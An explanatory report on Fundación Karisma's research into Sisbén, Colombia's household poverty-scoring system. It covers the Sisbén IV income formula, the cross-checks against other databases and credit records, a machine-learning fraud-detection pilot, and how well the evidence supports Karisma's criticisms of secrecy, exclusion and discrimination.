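# Fundación Karisma's research on Sisbén, Colombia's poverty scoring system

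## What is Sisbén, and what did Karisma set out to study?

Sisbén is the Colombian state's system for ranking households by poverty. Its full name translates as System for the Identification of Potential Beneficiaries of Social Programmes. The agencies that run most national programmes, from cash transfers to subsidised health insurance, use its results to decide who may apply. The National Planning Department (DNP), which answers to the president's office, designs the formula and runs the database. In September 2016 the database held records on 35.8 million people, roughly three-quarters of the population. An income-based classification, the Universal Income Registry, began to replace Sisbén in 2026.

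From about 2019, the Bogotá digital rights group Fundación Karisma studied Sisbén IV, the fourth version of the system, and the data projects around it. The best-known result, Joan López's *Experimenting with poverty* (2020), accuses the government of having turned from looking for the poor to looking for liars. Judging that accusation requires some knowledge of how Sisbén scores households.

### From a home visit to a benefit

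Sisbén consists of a database of personal information and an algorithm, a set of rules that sorts each household automatically. López explained this in a later Karisma report, *Recomendaciones de derechos humanos para la regulación del uso de datos* (2023). CONPES, the council of ministers that approves economic and social policy, described the procedure in *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), usually called CONPES 3877.

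A household asks its municipal Sisbén office for a survey, unless surveyors have already reached it during a sweep of poor districts. A municipal worker visits the home, where one person answers for everyone who lives there. The mayor's office sends the answers to the DNP, which checks them, runs the formula, certifies the result and passes it to the agencies in charge of the programmes. In 2016 the whole process took three months on average, and up to nine in some municipalities.

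Each agency sets its own cut-off, the score beyond which a household may not apply. Until 2021, scores ran from 0 (poorest) to 100. López found four anti-poverty programmes with cut-offs of 30 or lower, Colombia Mayor (a subsidy for poor older people) at 39, and a broader set above 50, including subsidised health insurance and university scholarships. A low enough score let a household apply but did not guarantee a benefit, because agencies added their own conditions and budgets ran out.

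A small rise in score can make someone ineligible for a program if it crosses the cut-off, as an invented example shows. Suppose a 70-year-old street vendor in Medellín scores 38 and can apply to Colombia Mayor. After she makes small improvements to her house, a surveyor returns and her score rises to 40. She can no longer apply, although she earns the same as before. If her score had instead risen from 20 to 22, she would have stayed under every national cut-off.

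A two-point change is small on this scale. CONPES described a real household whose score fell from 12 to 5.1 when it reported living in a single room instead of a house, with no other changes. CONPES presented the case as suspected manipulation, but a surveyor's error would have changed the score just as much. Local politicians understood early how answers affected scores. According to a 2010 policy note from the Universidad de los Andes, which summarises research by Camacho and Conover, scores began to cluster just below 47, then the cut-off for health subsidies, after the first version's formula became public in 1997. On one day in 2002, 45,000 people in different municipalities gave almost identical answers.

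### Why Colombia began to score households

López dates Sisbén's origin to 1994, in the aftermath of the Latin American debt crisis. Governments needed foreign support, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund favoured privatisation, austerity and targeting, which means giving a benefit only to people selected as poor. In López's account, Colombia replaced universal benefits with a welfare state that supports only the poorest and therefore has to identify them individually.

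The dates are correct. A 1993 law introduced targeting, a 1994 CONPES document called for a household classification form, and municipalities began to use Sisbén in 1995. The austerity part of the story fits less well. The 1991 constitution required more social spending, which rose from about 1.5 trillion pesos in 1991 to 5.8 trillion in 1996, according to DNP figures in the Universidad de los Andes note. Officials wanted a tool to direct a growing budget. Targeted programmes were also not always narrow. Health insurance reached 97% of Colombians by the end of 2015, largely through the subsidised scheme, which used Sisbén as its entry test. But López is right about how much social programmes came to depend on Sisbén. In January 2024, a government text published by the legal news outlet Ámbito Jurídico (2024) still described Sisbén as part of how the state distributes resources in most social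 programmes.

### Guessing at poverty from walls and floors

Household incomes are hard to check in Colombia because many workers have informal jobs, which seldom leave a payslip. López cites official figures that put the share at 47%. The state therefore uses a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from traits that a visitor can easily observe. On the Sisbén IV questionnaire, published by the Gobernación del Quindío (a departmental government), surveyors record whether the floor is marble, tile, cement or bare earth, whether the walls are brick or zinc sheeting and cardboard, and whether the family owns or rents. A formula gives each answer a weight.

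Each of these traits is associated with poverty on average but misleads in some cases. A community leader from an informal settlement in Bucaramanga complained to the DNP that families living beside the river in houses made of boards and plastic sheeting got higher scores because they owned a television and a stereo. A proxy test will always make both exclusion errors, which leave out people who meet the programme's definition of poverty, and inclusion errors, which let in people who do not.

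### The income formula of Sisbén IV

By 2014 the DNP suspected that the third version was making too many of both. CONPES reported that the share of registered people scoring below 50 rose from 70% in 2011 to 78% in 2015. Over the same years, monetary poverty, which counts people with too little income, fell from 34% to 28% of the population. Multidimensional poverty, which counts deprivations in areas such as schooling, health and housing, fell from 29% to 20%.

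That comparison is imprecise because the poverty rates cover the whole country, while the Sisbén share covers only people who had registered, 74% of whom still had answers on file from 2009 to 2011. The DNP got better evidence from a simulation, in which its analysts applied the Sisbén III formula to households in a national living-conditions survey that also contained separate measures of poverty. Measured against monetary poverty, the exclusion error had risen from 19.8% to 28.5% by 2015, and the inclusion error from 46.8% to 49.9%. Measured against multidimensional poverty, the exclusion error had stayed near 17%. The formula was missing people with inadequate incomes whose homes and schooling looked adequate.

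CONPES proposed to estimate each household's "income-generating capacity". The equation is a regression:

ln(y) = X·β + μ

In this equation, y is household income per person, and X is a list of the household's traits, covering its members' ages and other demographic facts, their work, the dwelling, their assets and their health. β is the set of weights on those traits, and μ is the part of income that the traits don't explain. The DNP calculates the weights from the 2015 round of a large household survey in which the national statistics office asks people about their incomes. It then applies the weights to the answers in the Sisbén database to predict each household's income, and ranks the households from lowest to highest.

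CONPES chose quantile regression, which predicts a chosen point in the range of incomes among similar households, such as the median, rather than the average that ordinary regression predicts. In tests, it came closest to reproducing the official poverty figures. The DNP was to estimate separate weights for the urban and rural parts of each department, and a separate model for Bogotá. Under Sisbén III, identical households in Bogotá and Pasto received identical scores, although poverty was far more common in Pasto. CONPES published the equation and the kinds of variables in it, but the DNP has kept the weights confidential.

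The first Sisbén tried to approximate household income, the second and third versions measured living standards instead, and Sisbén IV combined the two. Using income was therefore less new than both the reform's promoters and its critics implied. To show the benefit of the new method, CONPES compared two families with the same Sisbén III score, one living on 260,000 pesos per person and the other on 570,000. Under Sisbén IV they would score 36.7 and 66.1.

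Even so, estimating income is different from verifying it, which would mean checking what a particular person earned. The formula gives the income that households with certain traits tend to have, so two neighbours with the same type of walls, schooling and work receive the same figure, even if one sells half as much at the market. López insists on this distinction but makes a small mistake in the report, describing the new score as including the probability that a person has a certain income, when the equation produces an amount. Separately from the estimate, the DNP also planned to compare survey answers with other databases.

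López describes the new component as an attempt to reduce the number of people who could claim benefits. Officially, the reform was meant to remove some people and admit others. On the day CONPES approved it, the DNP issued a press release, *Aprobada reforma al Sisbén para hacer justicia social* (2016), and in the full headline also promised to "punish the cheats". The DNP estimated in the release that exclusion errors kept about 3.7 million poor people out of subsidised health insurance, and said the new method would let them in. In 2016, nobody could know whether the reform would remove more people than it admitted.

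### Four groups in place of a score

CONPES had planned an index from 0 to 100, but by the time Sisbén IV took effect in March 2021, the DNP had replaced the score with four lettered groups, each with numbered subgroups. Daniel Gómez, a DNP official, gave that date in *Implementación del Sisbén IV* (2021). The definitions below come from Alcaldía de Medellín's *Presentacion SISBEN IV 2026* (2026), and the head counts come from a presentation by Laura Pabón of the DNP, *Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios de Programas Sociales* (2022).

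| Group | Meaning | Subgroups | People, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extreme poverty | A1 to A5 | 9.6 million |
| B | Moderate poverty | B1 to B7 | 10.7 million |
| C | Vulnerable: at risk of falling into poverty | C1 to C18 | 7.5 million |
| D | Neither poor nor vulnerable | D1 to D21 | 2.3 million |

A household in A1 has the lowest estimated capacity to earn. Agencies still set cut-offs, but now by group or subgroup, and one threshold applies to the whole country instead of the three used in Sisbén III. The vendor in Medellín would still face an abrupt loss of eligibility at the cut-off. López's 2020 report came out before the change and refers to scores throughout, even when discussing Sisbén IV, so its cut-off figures apply to the older system.

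### Karisma's question and its method

López, a historian and sociologist, led Karisma's research on large data systems in health and social protection for more than four years before moving to Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Juan Diego Castañeda coordinated the 2020 report. It was followed by *El SISBÉN IV, ciudadanía y redes sociales* (2022), which Karisma produced with a sociology research group at the Universidad del Rosario. Later work also includes López's *Datos y dignidad*, a guide to the fair use of data in social protection; the 2023 recommendations on regulation; and a submission with the campaign group Privacy International to the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty.

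For the 2020 report, López read policy papers, decrees, contracts, training materials for Sisbén staff, academic work and press coverage, and sent formal information requests to the DNP and other public bodies. The DNP declined to explain how it had chosen and measured the variables in the formula, so López worked without the formula. López also worked without household records or interviews with people the system had classified. These documents are good evidence of what officials planned, what they signed and how they justified it, but they cannot show how many families the new formula misclassified, and López gives no count.

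The approach is called data justice, a term López takes from earlier scholars. It combines the study of what digital systems can do with the older question of who gets what from the state and whose rights suffer in the process. It covers privacy, but also whether a person can find out why she lost a pension subsidy and do something about it.

López presents the report, which is about a household survey, as a contribution to the debate on artificial intelligence, while conceding that the technology is unsophisticated. López argues that discussion of AI, most of it from richer countries, focuses on speculative future risks or on whether a given product is "true" AI, and so overlooks the systems that states in the global south already use to score people, predict their behaviour and ration what they need. López also gives a practical reason for studying AI projects early. Governments announce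 them long before they build them, so researchers who wait for the finished product start work after the contracts have been signed.

The argument mostly holds whatever method produces the score, because a cut-off of 39 excludes the same people. It is fair to object that this makes the term broad enough to cover any points system, including the paper forms of 1995. The technology also soon became more complex. In 2022 Pabón credited machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules from data, with cutting Sisbén IV's classification errors by more than 20 points.

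## How did Sisbén IV use other databases, credit records and data analytics?

Sisbén depends on what people report about themselves, and by 2016 officials no longer trusted the answers. CONPES argued that many records were out of date, that others had been manipulated, and that the registries that could expose these problems were not connected. The DNP then gained legal power to compare records and signed an agreement with a credit bureau, and its data was used in a fraud-detection experiment. The comparisons became routine. There is no public account of how much the DNP used the credit agreement. The experiment produced results, but there is no sign that it became a working system.

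### From a mismatch to an exclusion

*Decreto 441 de 2017* (Función Pública, 2017), issued in March 2017, governs the checks. The DNP compares survey answers with its own and outside databases, and may also visit homes or follow up on records at random. If it finds a problem, it marks the record "under verification". This has an immediate effect because agencies may use only validated records to select beneficiaries.

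The DNP tells the municipality which records it has marked and why, with a copy to the municipal ombudsman. The municipality must notify the person at the address on the survey form, give the reason and explain the right to a defence. The person can try to clear the mark with a new survey. *Dudas y soluciones*, the Secretaría Distrital de Planeación's guide for Bogotá residents, lists a mark as a reason to request one. The municipality then either asks the DNP to validate the record or excludes it by a formal decision, which requires proof of at least one of the grounds for the mark. After an exclusion, each agency decides whether the person may stay in its programme. The DNP can exclude a record without the municipality only for a confirmed death, a duplicate, or a court or administrative order.

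The municipality has six months from the DNP's message to send its decision. López's 2023 report describes this as the time people have to resolve the problem, but the deadline applies to the municipality, and the person has no fixed period. If the letter arrives in the fifth month, she has a few weeks left. People can be marked for moving without requesting a new survey, yet the letter goes to their old address.

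Decree 441 has nine such grounds:

1. The person moved without requesting a new survey.
2. An official database lists the person as dead.
3. An answer changed without justification, on a question the DNP has selected.
4. An official database shows income above a limit, while the Sisbén score is below another limit. The DNP sets both.
5. A comparison with internal or external sources shows a change in circumstances that the municipality did not report.
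6. The municipality supplies information that calls for a check.
7. An agency that runs a social programme supplies such information.
8. The information is inaccurate or inconsistent.
9. The municipality or the DNP finds any other type of inconsistency.

The ninth ground lets the DNP add reasons for marking a record without a new decree, which makes the other eight almost unnecessary. It also means that a household cannot tell from the decree what will get its record marked. The procedure was still in use in 2025. Barranquilla's city government cited it in *Resolución 001 de 2025* and reminded households with marked records that they had to update them or face exclusion.

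### How many records, and how many databases?

The DNP started comparing databases in 2014, before it had the decree. In one exercise, which López describes in the 2020 report, it compared Sisbén with health and pension records and marked 653,000 records, just under 2% of the database, because the people in them appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. A publicity campaign followed, with examples of exorbitant salaries and dead people on the rolls. López objects that the government presented its own poor record-keeping as a victory over malicious citizens. The objection has some force, because a marked record doesn't prove fraud. A dead person's record may remain because nobody reported the death.

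López's counts of the linked databases vary. The 2020 report gives 34, the number the DNP planned to use. The 2023 report gives both 33 and 36. Its list of agreements names 33 databases, 31 held by 13 public bodies and two held by two credit bureaus. The report doesn't name the other three, so 33 is the safer number for agreements in place.

The later list also omits the tax authority, the chambers of commerce and individual records of medical treatment, all of which the DNP had planned to consult. It does include the vehicle registry, Indigenous census lists and the 2018 population census. Under the decree, public bodies must hand over their data without a contract or confidentiality agreement. An agreement is weak evidence that the DNP used the data, and Karisma could not find out what kind of access the DNP had to each database.

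### Consent under threat of exclusion

López quotes two clauses on the form that anyone who wanted a Sisbén IV survey had to accept. One said that people could not register if they withheld any of the requested information. The other put their answers under oath and warned that "any alleged falsehood identified through database cross-checks will generate exclusion" and legal action.

López argues that this is consent in name only, because a person who needs subsidised health insurance cannot realistically refuse. People may withdraw their data from Sisbén at any time, but they then lose the classification that lets them apply for benefits. The form's second clause was also harsher than the later decree. It allowed exclusion for an alleged falsehood, whereas the decree requires the municipality to first hear the person and establish that the ground for the mark is real.

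### The agreement with Experian

In August 2018 the DNP signed an information-sharing agreement with Experian, the Irish multinational that owns the Colombian credit bureau Datacrédito. Karisma obtained the text in 2019. According to the passages López quotes, the DNP wanted to compare people's Sisbén answers with financial records to judge their solvency more precisely.

For each loan, the data covered by the agreement included the type, original amount, balance, instalments and any arrears. For each credit card, they included the limit and how much of it the person had used. They also included the charges and arrears on each mobile phone line. The DNP also gained access to Quanto, an Experian product that estimates a person's income as a single figure with a lower and an upper limit.

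Quanto and the Sisbén IV formula both produce only estimates, so when they disagree, either may be wrong. Experian accepted no liability for the quality of what it supplied, saying that it relied on third parties' data and probabilistic methods. The decree also limits how the DNP can use Quanto's estimates. The income ground for a mark requires an official database, which Datacrédito is not, but a mismatch with Quanto could still lead to a mark under the grounds that cover external sources or "any other" inconsistency.

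In return, Experian received access to "non-confidential information" to develop applications and services for banks that lend to people on low incomes. López concludes that the exchange helped Experian build credit-risk profiles of the most vulnerable people. The quoted terms do not establish this, because non-confidential information could mean averages by district, and López does not show that Experian received anyone's individual answers. The DNP's side of the exchange is also poorly documented. By the time of the 2023 report, the DNP had an agreement with a second credit bureau, TransUnion, and Karisma still did not know in detail what information was involved. López does not say how many records the DNP marked because of credit data.

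### A model to detect fraud

The second project that López examined began as a tender in early 2019. iNNpulsa Colombia, a state-funded agency that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation, invited companies to build a model that would help to "measure and detect fraud in Sisben". The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which was already advising Colombia on a national big data strategy under a 2017 contract, would support the winner. The terms, as López reports them, contained four questions:

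- Which patterns of behaviour mark people as prone to altering their score fraudulently?
- What incentives lead people to change their behaviour, and who is altering their details to keep a benefit?
- Which combinations of programmes and personal traits identify people likely to move out of poverty?
- Which combinations of programmes are most effective at lifting people out of vulnerability and past the cut-off?

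López argues that the project ignored the public aim of protecting people and sought only efficiency and the elimination of fraud. That is too harsh on the last two questions, which any social ministry might ask. But the first two do start from suspicion, because they try to infer from a person's data whether she is likely to cheat before anyone has investigated her.

iNNpulsa offered the winner data from Sisbén, school and university enrolment records, and data on conditional cash transfers. The company could propose further sources. The tender defined big data with examples such as call records and card transactions, but these were not among the sources on offer. It also had a commercial aim. The chosen company would learn from MIT, and iNNpulsa wanted the pilots to strengthen Colombia's data industry. On a project page, Data-Pop Alliance's *National Big Data Strategy for Colombia*, the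 research group that worked with MIT likewise includes fostering the digital economy among the strategy's four objectives.

López's report stops at the tender, but the pilot went ahead. According to *Modelo de proyectos de Big Data* (Bravo, Lozano and colleagues, 2020), a manual that came out of the MIT contract, iNNpulsa hired the company Data Innova. Data Innova worked with records from social programmes and from Sisbén III, not Sisbén IV. As a test, it also compared Sisbén data with records from the vehicle and business registries, the health system's fund and the agency that oversees pension contributions.

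Data Innova looked for "anomalies", meaning surveys that do not reflect a person's real circumstances. This is a broader category than fraud, and Bravo and colleagues attribute anomalies partly to the cost of keeping the database up to date. Elsewhere in the manual, though, they call the pilot fraud detection. The company tried four machine-learning models. The best two were gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and a neural network designed for sequences of data. (A version of gradient boosting also served to classify households in Sisbén IV, according to fAIr LAC.)

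Both models scored just over 0.9 for area under the curve, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen ordinary record. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In a group of 4,000 people, the models detected 71% and 72% of the anomalies. Bravo and colleagues do not report how many ordinary records the models flagged by mistake, which is the figure that matters most to the people concerned.

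Anomalies are rare, so false alarms are a serious problem. *Estadística III para Ingenieros de Sistemas*, a set of lecture slides (Ramirez Soto, 2023), describes a Sisbén fraud-detection exercise that appears to be the same project. In it, 122,401 of 38 million people, or about 0.3%, were labeled as anomalies. If a model caught 72% of anomalies and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else (a rate invented here for illustration), then among 100,000 people it would correctly flag about 230 and wrongly flag almost 5,000. More than nine in ten of the people it flagged would have ordinary records.

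The most striking result came from checking 7,500 cases against the vehicle registry. In 88.6% of them, people who had told Sisbén they had no vehicle were registered as owners. The percentage seems to apply to vehicle owners rather than all Sisbén households, since Ramirez Soto gives almost the same figure as a share of people who had a vehicle. The vehicles may include motorcycles, like the one in the example on the slides, and some owners may have bought theirs after the survey. Still, this simple comparison of two lists supports the official view that self-reported answers can be badly wrong. The sources disagree more sharply on duplicates. Bravo and colleagues report just over 3,800 previously unreported ones, and Ramirez Soto about 300,000.

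On social mobility, Data Innova found that scores rose most often when people progressed from primary to secondary school or moved from subsidised to contributory health insurance. Scores also tended to rise among participants in programmes such as Más Familias en Acción, which pays cash transfers to poor families. These associations do not show that the programmes caused the increases.

Bravo and colleagues recommended that the DNP add changes in vehicle ownership and cooking method to its possible alerts. They also reported that the state had too little computing capacity to prepare the data properly and therefore could not replicate the results or use the models afterwards. They advised officials to avoid "black box" algorithms whose workings people cannot follow, such as deep neural networks, but one of the pilot's two best models was a neural network.

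### When an unusual household becomes a suspect

The DNP also helped develop a tool with the Inter-American Development Bank (BID). The tool, first called SISBEN ML, searches survey data for households that are atypical of their area. It learns from the data what is normal in each place, without examples of confirmed errors, and highlights doubtful answers for a human reviewer, such as a building material that is rare in the neighbourhood. BID presents this as cheaper than having staff read surveys one by one, and as a better way to choose cases for review than random sampling.

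The DNP added a similar idea to its rules in 2021. According to López's 2023 report, version 2.0 of the Sisbén IV operating manual added statistical reasons for marking a record as under verification. They include the number of people in a dwelling, repeated updates, changes of address and an "analysis of near neighbours", which looks for unusual data within a small geographical area. López describes these marks as planned and gives no figures for their use. It is also unclear whether the DNP relied on the BID tool for them.

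Comparing neighbours' answers can reveal invented ones, but it also flags people who really are different. Suppose the street vendor in Medellín rents a shack with zinc walls behind a row of brick houses. Her answers are unusual for the street because she is poorer than her neighbours, and she is the kind of person Sisbén is supposed to find. A surveyor's visit could quickly confirm her answers. The comparison does little harm if it only decides where to send the surveyor, but it does a good deal more if her record loses its valid status while she waits for the visit.

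Treating repeated updates as suspicious is harder to defend. The decree requires people to keep their information current and request a new survey when they move. Someone who moves often can receive a mark for not reporting the moves and, under the manual, also for reporting them. People already have to wait six months after their results to request another survey, which limits how often they can try for a better classification.

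### Data collected for social policy

Karisma's main legal objection is that these projects used the data for something other than its original purpose. Colombia's data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012, allows organisations to use personal data only for the purpose for which they collected it, and restricts who may receive it. López argues that people give Sisbén intimate details to obtain social benefits, so the state may use them only for social policy and redistribution. Helping a credit bureau develop products, or a company gain experience in data analysis, is a different purpose. López considers the breach worse because people never had a real chance to object.

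Officials would reply that checking is part of the original purpose. Bravo and colleagues argue for looking for anomalies because, when a programme has limited funds, a wrong record can send money to someone who needs it less. Decree 441 expressly authorises comparisons with outside databases, and allows the DNP to sign agreements for exchanges that are useful to Sisbén's objectives and help validate its data.

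That reply covers most of the database checks and, at least under Sisbén's own rules, the half of the Experian agreement under which the DNP received information. It does not easily cover the other half, because new credit products for banks do not help validate Sisbén records. Officials could argue that access to credit helps poor people, but the decree tells survey respondents that the government will use their information to guide its social policies, and a bank loan is hard to count as social policy.

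In the fraud pilot, iNNpulsa used the same data both to look for faulty records, which serves Sisbén, and to help build a data industry, which does not. In their manual, Bravo and colleagues advise officials to ask whether people know why they are providing their data. The pilot used Sisbén III records, and many people in them had answered the survey years before iNNpulsa published its tender.

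## How well does the evidence support Karisma's criticisms?

Karisma accuses the DNP of secrecy, of excluding people without a fair procedure, and of discriminating against the poor. The DNP admits the secrecy, so the dispute there is over whether it is justified. Karisma documented weaknesses in how the state handles doubtful records. But it did not establish how many people wrongly lost benefits, or whether Sisbén IV serves some groups of poor people worse than others.

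### Why the DNP keeps the formula secret

In 2019 Karisma asked the DNP for the studies behind its choice of variables, the units of measurement, and details of the variables that predict income-generating capacity. The DNP refused. In the reply, which López quotes in the 2020 report, officials said that disclosure might lead people to falsify their records and so compromise "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country".

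That phrase comes from Colombia's 2014 transparency law, Law 1712, which lists macroeconomic and financial stability among the interests that can justify withholding information. Under the same law, the public body must prove that disclosure would cause a present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest in access. The passages López quotes describe a risk but include no estimate of how many people would cheat or what it would cost.

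López returned to the refusal in the 2023 report, objecting that the 2003 study behind the DNP's position offers no proof and blames municipal authorities for the manipulation. Camacho and Conover provide better evidence. They found that scores clustered after the first formula was released, and more so where mayoral elections were more competitive. The DNP is therefore right that people have exploited a known formula on a large scale, and López is right that local politics had a lot to do with it. But the role of local politics does not make publication any safer, because mayors would see the published weights too.

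The risk of fraud is a much weaker reason to withhold the rest of what Karisma requested. A surveyor who knows how many pesos of predicted income a cement floor adds can help a friend cheat, but a study of why the DNP included flooring is far less useful for that. CONPES had already published the equation and the kinds of variables it uses in 2016. The DNP could also publish error rates by region without revealing any weights.

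The new database checks reduce the need for secrecy only for some answers. If someone hides a car or a pension contribution, the DNP can find it in another registry. No registry records whether a family's floor is cement or bare earth, so the weights on housing would still be easy to exploit if they were published.

Secrecy also harms people who have no intention of cheating. The DNP's website shows a person's group, the date of the last survey and whether the record is valid. Suppose the street vendor in Medellín is one subgroup above the cut-off. She can use habeas data, her constitutional right to know and correct her data, to fix a wrong answer about her floor. But she cannot learn that way whether the floor made any difference, so she cannot judge whether correcting it is worth the one survey request she can make every six months.

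In 2025 the Constitutional Court strengthened the case for disclosure when, in ruling T-067, it ordered the government to give the source code of CoronApp, its COVID-19 app, to a citizen who had requested it. An agency can now hardly treat code as secret simply because it is code. But knowing how CoronApp worked didn't help anyone obtain a subsidy, whereas the DNP can point to a specific risk from disclosure and a historical example. The ruling therefore undermines the DNP's blanket refusal more than its refusal to publish the weights.

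### Getting into the database

A poor person can miss out on a benefit because nobody has surveyed her, the formula puts her in too high a group, the DNP marks her record, or the programme has run out of money. Karisma mostly criticises the survey and the DNP's marking of records.

López's 2023 report describes several obstacles to being surveyed. The 2016 reform provided national funding only for the first round of surveys, although the DNP wanted a database that would reflect changes in people's lives. The DNP can supervise municipal Sisbén offices, but López considers its powers very limited and finds that they have not shortened the waits. The decree governing Sisbén also does not state that access to a survey is a fundamental right.

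Some people refused to be surveyed, and even the most accurate formula cannot assess a family without that information. In the 2020 report, López cites local press accounts of residents who refused interviews because they feared a change in their score. Officials added to the fear by warning that "only those who tell the truth" would remain.

López also cites a 2018 story in the newspaper *Diario del Sur*, whose headline says that Sisbén IV had tripled the scores of vulnerable people in Nariño, a department in the south-west. This is weak evidence of exclusion. Sisbén IV did not take effect until 2021, and it used a different scale from its predecessor, so a higher score did not necessarily leave someone worse off. The story does help explain why people were afraid.

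Poor communication made such fears harder to correct. In a study published by Fundación Karisma, Oscar Maldonado and Laura Daniela Gómez of the Universidad del Rosario looked at how people find and share information about Sisbén on social media. According to López, they found that official communication was concentrated on Twitter, while vulnerable people were more likely to use Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. López adds that the World Bank had also noted too little work with community leaders and neighbourhood councils. The study casts doubt on the assumption that people know the rules they are supposed to follow, but it cannot measure how many people lost a benefit through confusion, and it misses those who are not online.

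### Who has to prove what?

López's main legal objection is that the system makes poor people prove their innocence. This is only partly true under the 2017 decree, because the municipality must establish a ground before it excludes anyone. But in practice the person often has to get the mark removed herself, and she cannot gain new benefits in the meantime.

The objection is stronger against the draft rules for the Social Household Registry, which was to join Sisbén data with programme records and other databases. Under the draft that López analysed in 2023, the DNP would change a person's data based on another database and tell municipalities about the changes twice a year. The municipality would then tell the person, who would have three months to prove the change wrong. If officials did not accept the proof, the new data would stand.

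This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the person least able to meet it. Suppose the vendor once cleaned offices, and her former employer still reports her as an employee by mistake. The registry would show a salary, and she would have to prove by a deadline that she does not receive it. Street vendors have no payslips to show what they earn instead.

López also warns that automatic updates could exclude large numbers of people during a sudden crisis, such as a pandemic or a natural disaster, because administrative records may not reflect what has just happened to a household. The same can happen to a single family after a death, a job loss or a serious illness. López cites five Constitutional Court rulings on illness, issued between 2003 and 2015.

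Officials argue for automatic updates because survey answers also go out of date, often by years. If the vendor's neighbour loses a formal job, a link to the pension records could register the loss before a surveyor visits. Automatic updates can therefore correct errors as well as create them, and López gives no figures showing which effect is larger.

The complaint about missing appeals also needs qualifying. López writes that there is neither a plan for handling appeals, corrections and reparations nor any public information about it. Yet the decree provides for a defence, and López's own account of the draft includes a three-month appeal. The complaint about reparations is harder to answer, because correcting a record may restore a person's eligibility but does not by itself repay the transfers she missed while it was wrong.

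People can also go to court using the *tutela*, a procedure for protecting fundamental rights in which a judge must decide within ten days. Many Sisbén disputes have reached the Constitutional Court this way, including T-716 of 2017, on unfair design, and T-192 of 2019, on good faith. Good faith is central to López's argument because Article 83 of the constitution requires authorities to presume it in people's dealings with them. A mismatch between two databases is a reason to ask questions, but it does not overcome that presumption on its own.

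These cases show that the problems are real and that courts take them seriously. But the cases can't establish how common the problems are, because only people who know their rights and have time to pursue them reach a judge. A court order also comes after the harm is done and usually helps only one household.

### How many people does Sisbén wrongly exclude?

Karisma's 2020 report did not measure how often Sisbén wrongly excludes poor people. The DNP estimated that the formula missed 28.5% of people in monetary poverty, but that figure is for Sisbén III and does not cover the database checks that worry Karisma most.

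Any such figure depends on a definition of poverty. *Los conceptos de pobreza en los instrumentos de focalización*, a study of how officials designed Sisbén, treats that definition as a normative choice that affects households. Sisbén used non-monetary concepts of poverty, but evaluators compared its results with indicators such as income. A family with a solid house and almost no earnings could therefore be correctly excluded under Sisbén's concept of poverty but count as an exclusion error when measured by income. This is why the DNP's two exclusion error figures for Sisbén III differ so much.

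Researchers at the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a US research organisation, and the Universidad de los Andes later studied the question Karisma had left open, looking at Familias en Acción, the cash-transfer programme that ran from 1999 until Renta Ciudadana replaced it in 2023. In the university's *Equidad y transferencias monetarias en Colombia*, they describe measuring the share of eligible people who did not get into the programme and identifying the barriers that kept them out.

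The full case study, published by AIR (2025), separates coverage of the eligible population from coverage of the poor population. Suppose that out of 100 poor families, Sisbén classifies 80 as eligible and the programme pays 60. The programme then reaches 60% of the poor but 75% of the eligible. Twenty families miss out because Sisbén classifies them as ineligible. Another 20 are eligible but still miss out, perhaps because they don't know how to enrol or there are no places left. A better formula would help only the 20 families classified as ineligible.

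AIR similarly separates causes of exclusion in the programme's design, such as the targeting tool and the choice of areas, from those in its implementation, such as poor data, manipulation and barriers to enrolment. This framework is more useful than blaming the algorithm for every exclusion. It is less informative about Sisbén IV, because Familias en Acción relied on earlier versions of Sisbén for most of its existence.

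A later policy brief by AIR (2026), which compares Colombia with Brazil and Mexico, associates wider coverage with lower exclusion errors in general. If a programme has money for only half of the people who qualify, even a perfect ranking will exclude the other half.

The most recent criticism is Amnesty International's *Colombia: Calculated exclusion* (2026), published on 3 December. According to *Sisbén* (Rodríguez Rincón, 2026), an article in the newspaper El Espectador, *Colombia* examines why Colombia Mayor and Renta Ciudadana fail to reach many people who could receive them, and what part the Sisbén algorithm plays. The article's headline refers to millions of poor Colombians excluded from subsidies.

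In a press release carried by Tolerance.ca, *Colombie. Le ciblage automatisé et les lacunes du système de protection sociale*, Amnesty holds automated systems such as Sisbén responsible, together with other structural problems, for leaving "millions" without benefits. This supports Karisma's general concern, but it does not show that Sisbén misclassified millions of people. The programme, rather than the formula, has failed someone who is in the right group but still waiting for a place in Colombia Mayor.

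### Discrimination against the poor, or among them?

Karisma uses "discrimination" for two different problems. Under the heading of equality and non-discrimination in the guide *Datos y dignidad*, López Solano calls for classifications that account for differences between groups, and for an end to disproportionate burdens, suspicion and stigma. These problems can occur separately, since a system could treat all poor people equally badly, or treat them politely while missing far more migrants than citizens.

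There is good evidence that poor people as a class bear unequal burdens. To apply for help, they must answer 77 questions about their homes, health and earnings, and the state may compare the answers with their loan and phone bills. The 2023 report contrasts this with tax and industrial policy. López says those policies aim to be clear, transparent and based on trust, while social protection is arbitrary, opaque and based on distrust.

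The contrast between taxpayers and people who apply for benefits is too sharp. Tax authorities also compare what people declare with reports from employers and banks, and officials can reasonably argue that anyone who asks for public money should accept some checks. Other benefits are a better comparison. When López wrote the 2020 report, public education and subsidies for household utilities did not depend on an individual profile, so the state could deliver help without one. Mistakes also have different consequences, since a taxpayer wrongly suspected of hiding income may face an unpleasant dispute, while a poor pensioner may lose the money she buys food with.

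Unequal results among poor people require a different kind of evidence. For any group *g*, the exclusion error is:

E(g) = poor people in *g* whom the system leaves out ÷ all poor people in *g*

If Sisbén missed 30% of poor migrants and 20% of poor citizens, the gap would be evidence of unequal treatment, even if no official intended it. López lists groups that the constitution gives special protection, including older people, people with disabilities and victims of violence, but does not calculate Sisbén's error rate for any of them.

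AIR's policy brief comes closer to supporting Karisma's criticisms. In Colombia, its researchers found that migrants (especially Venezuelans), people without identity documents, and Indigenous, Rrom (Colombian Roma) and Afro-descendant people were under-represented among those who gained access to the programmes. This is evidence of unequal access for groups that Karisma had reason to worry about.

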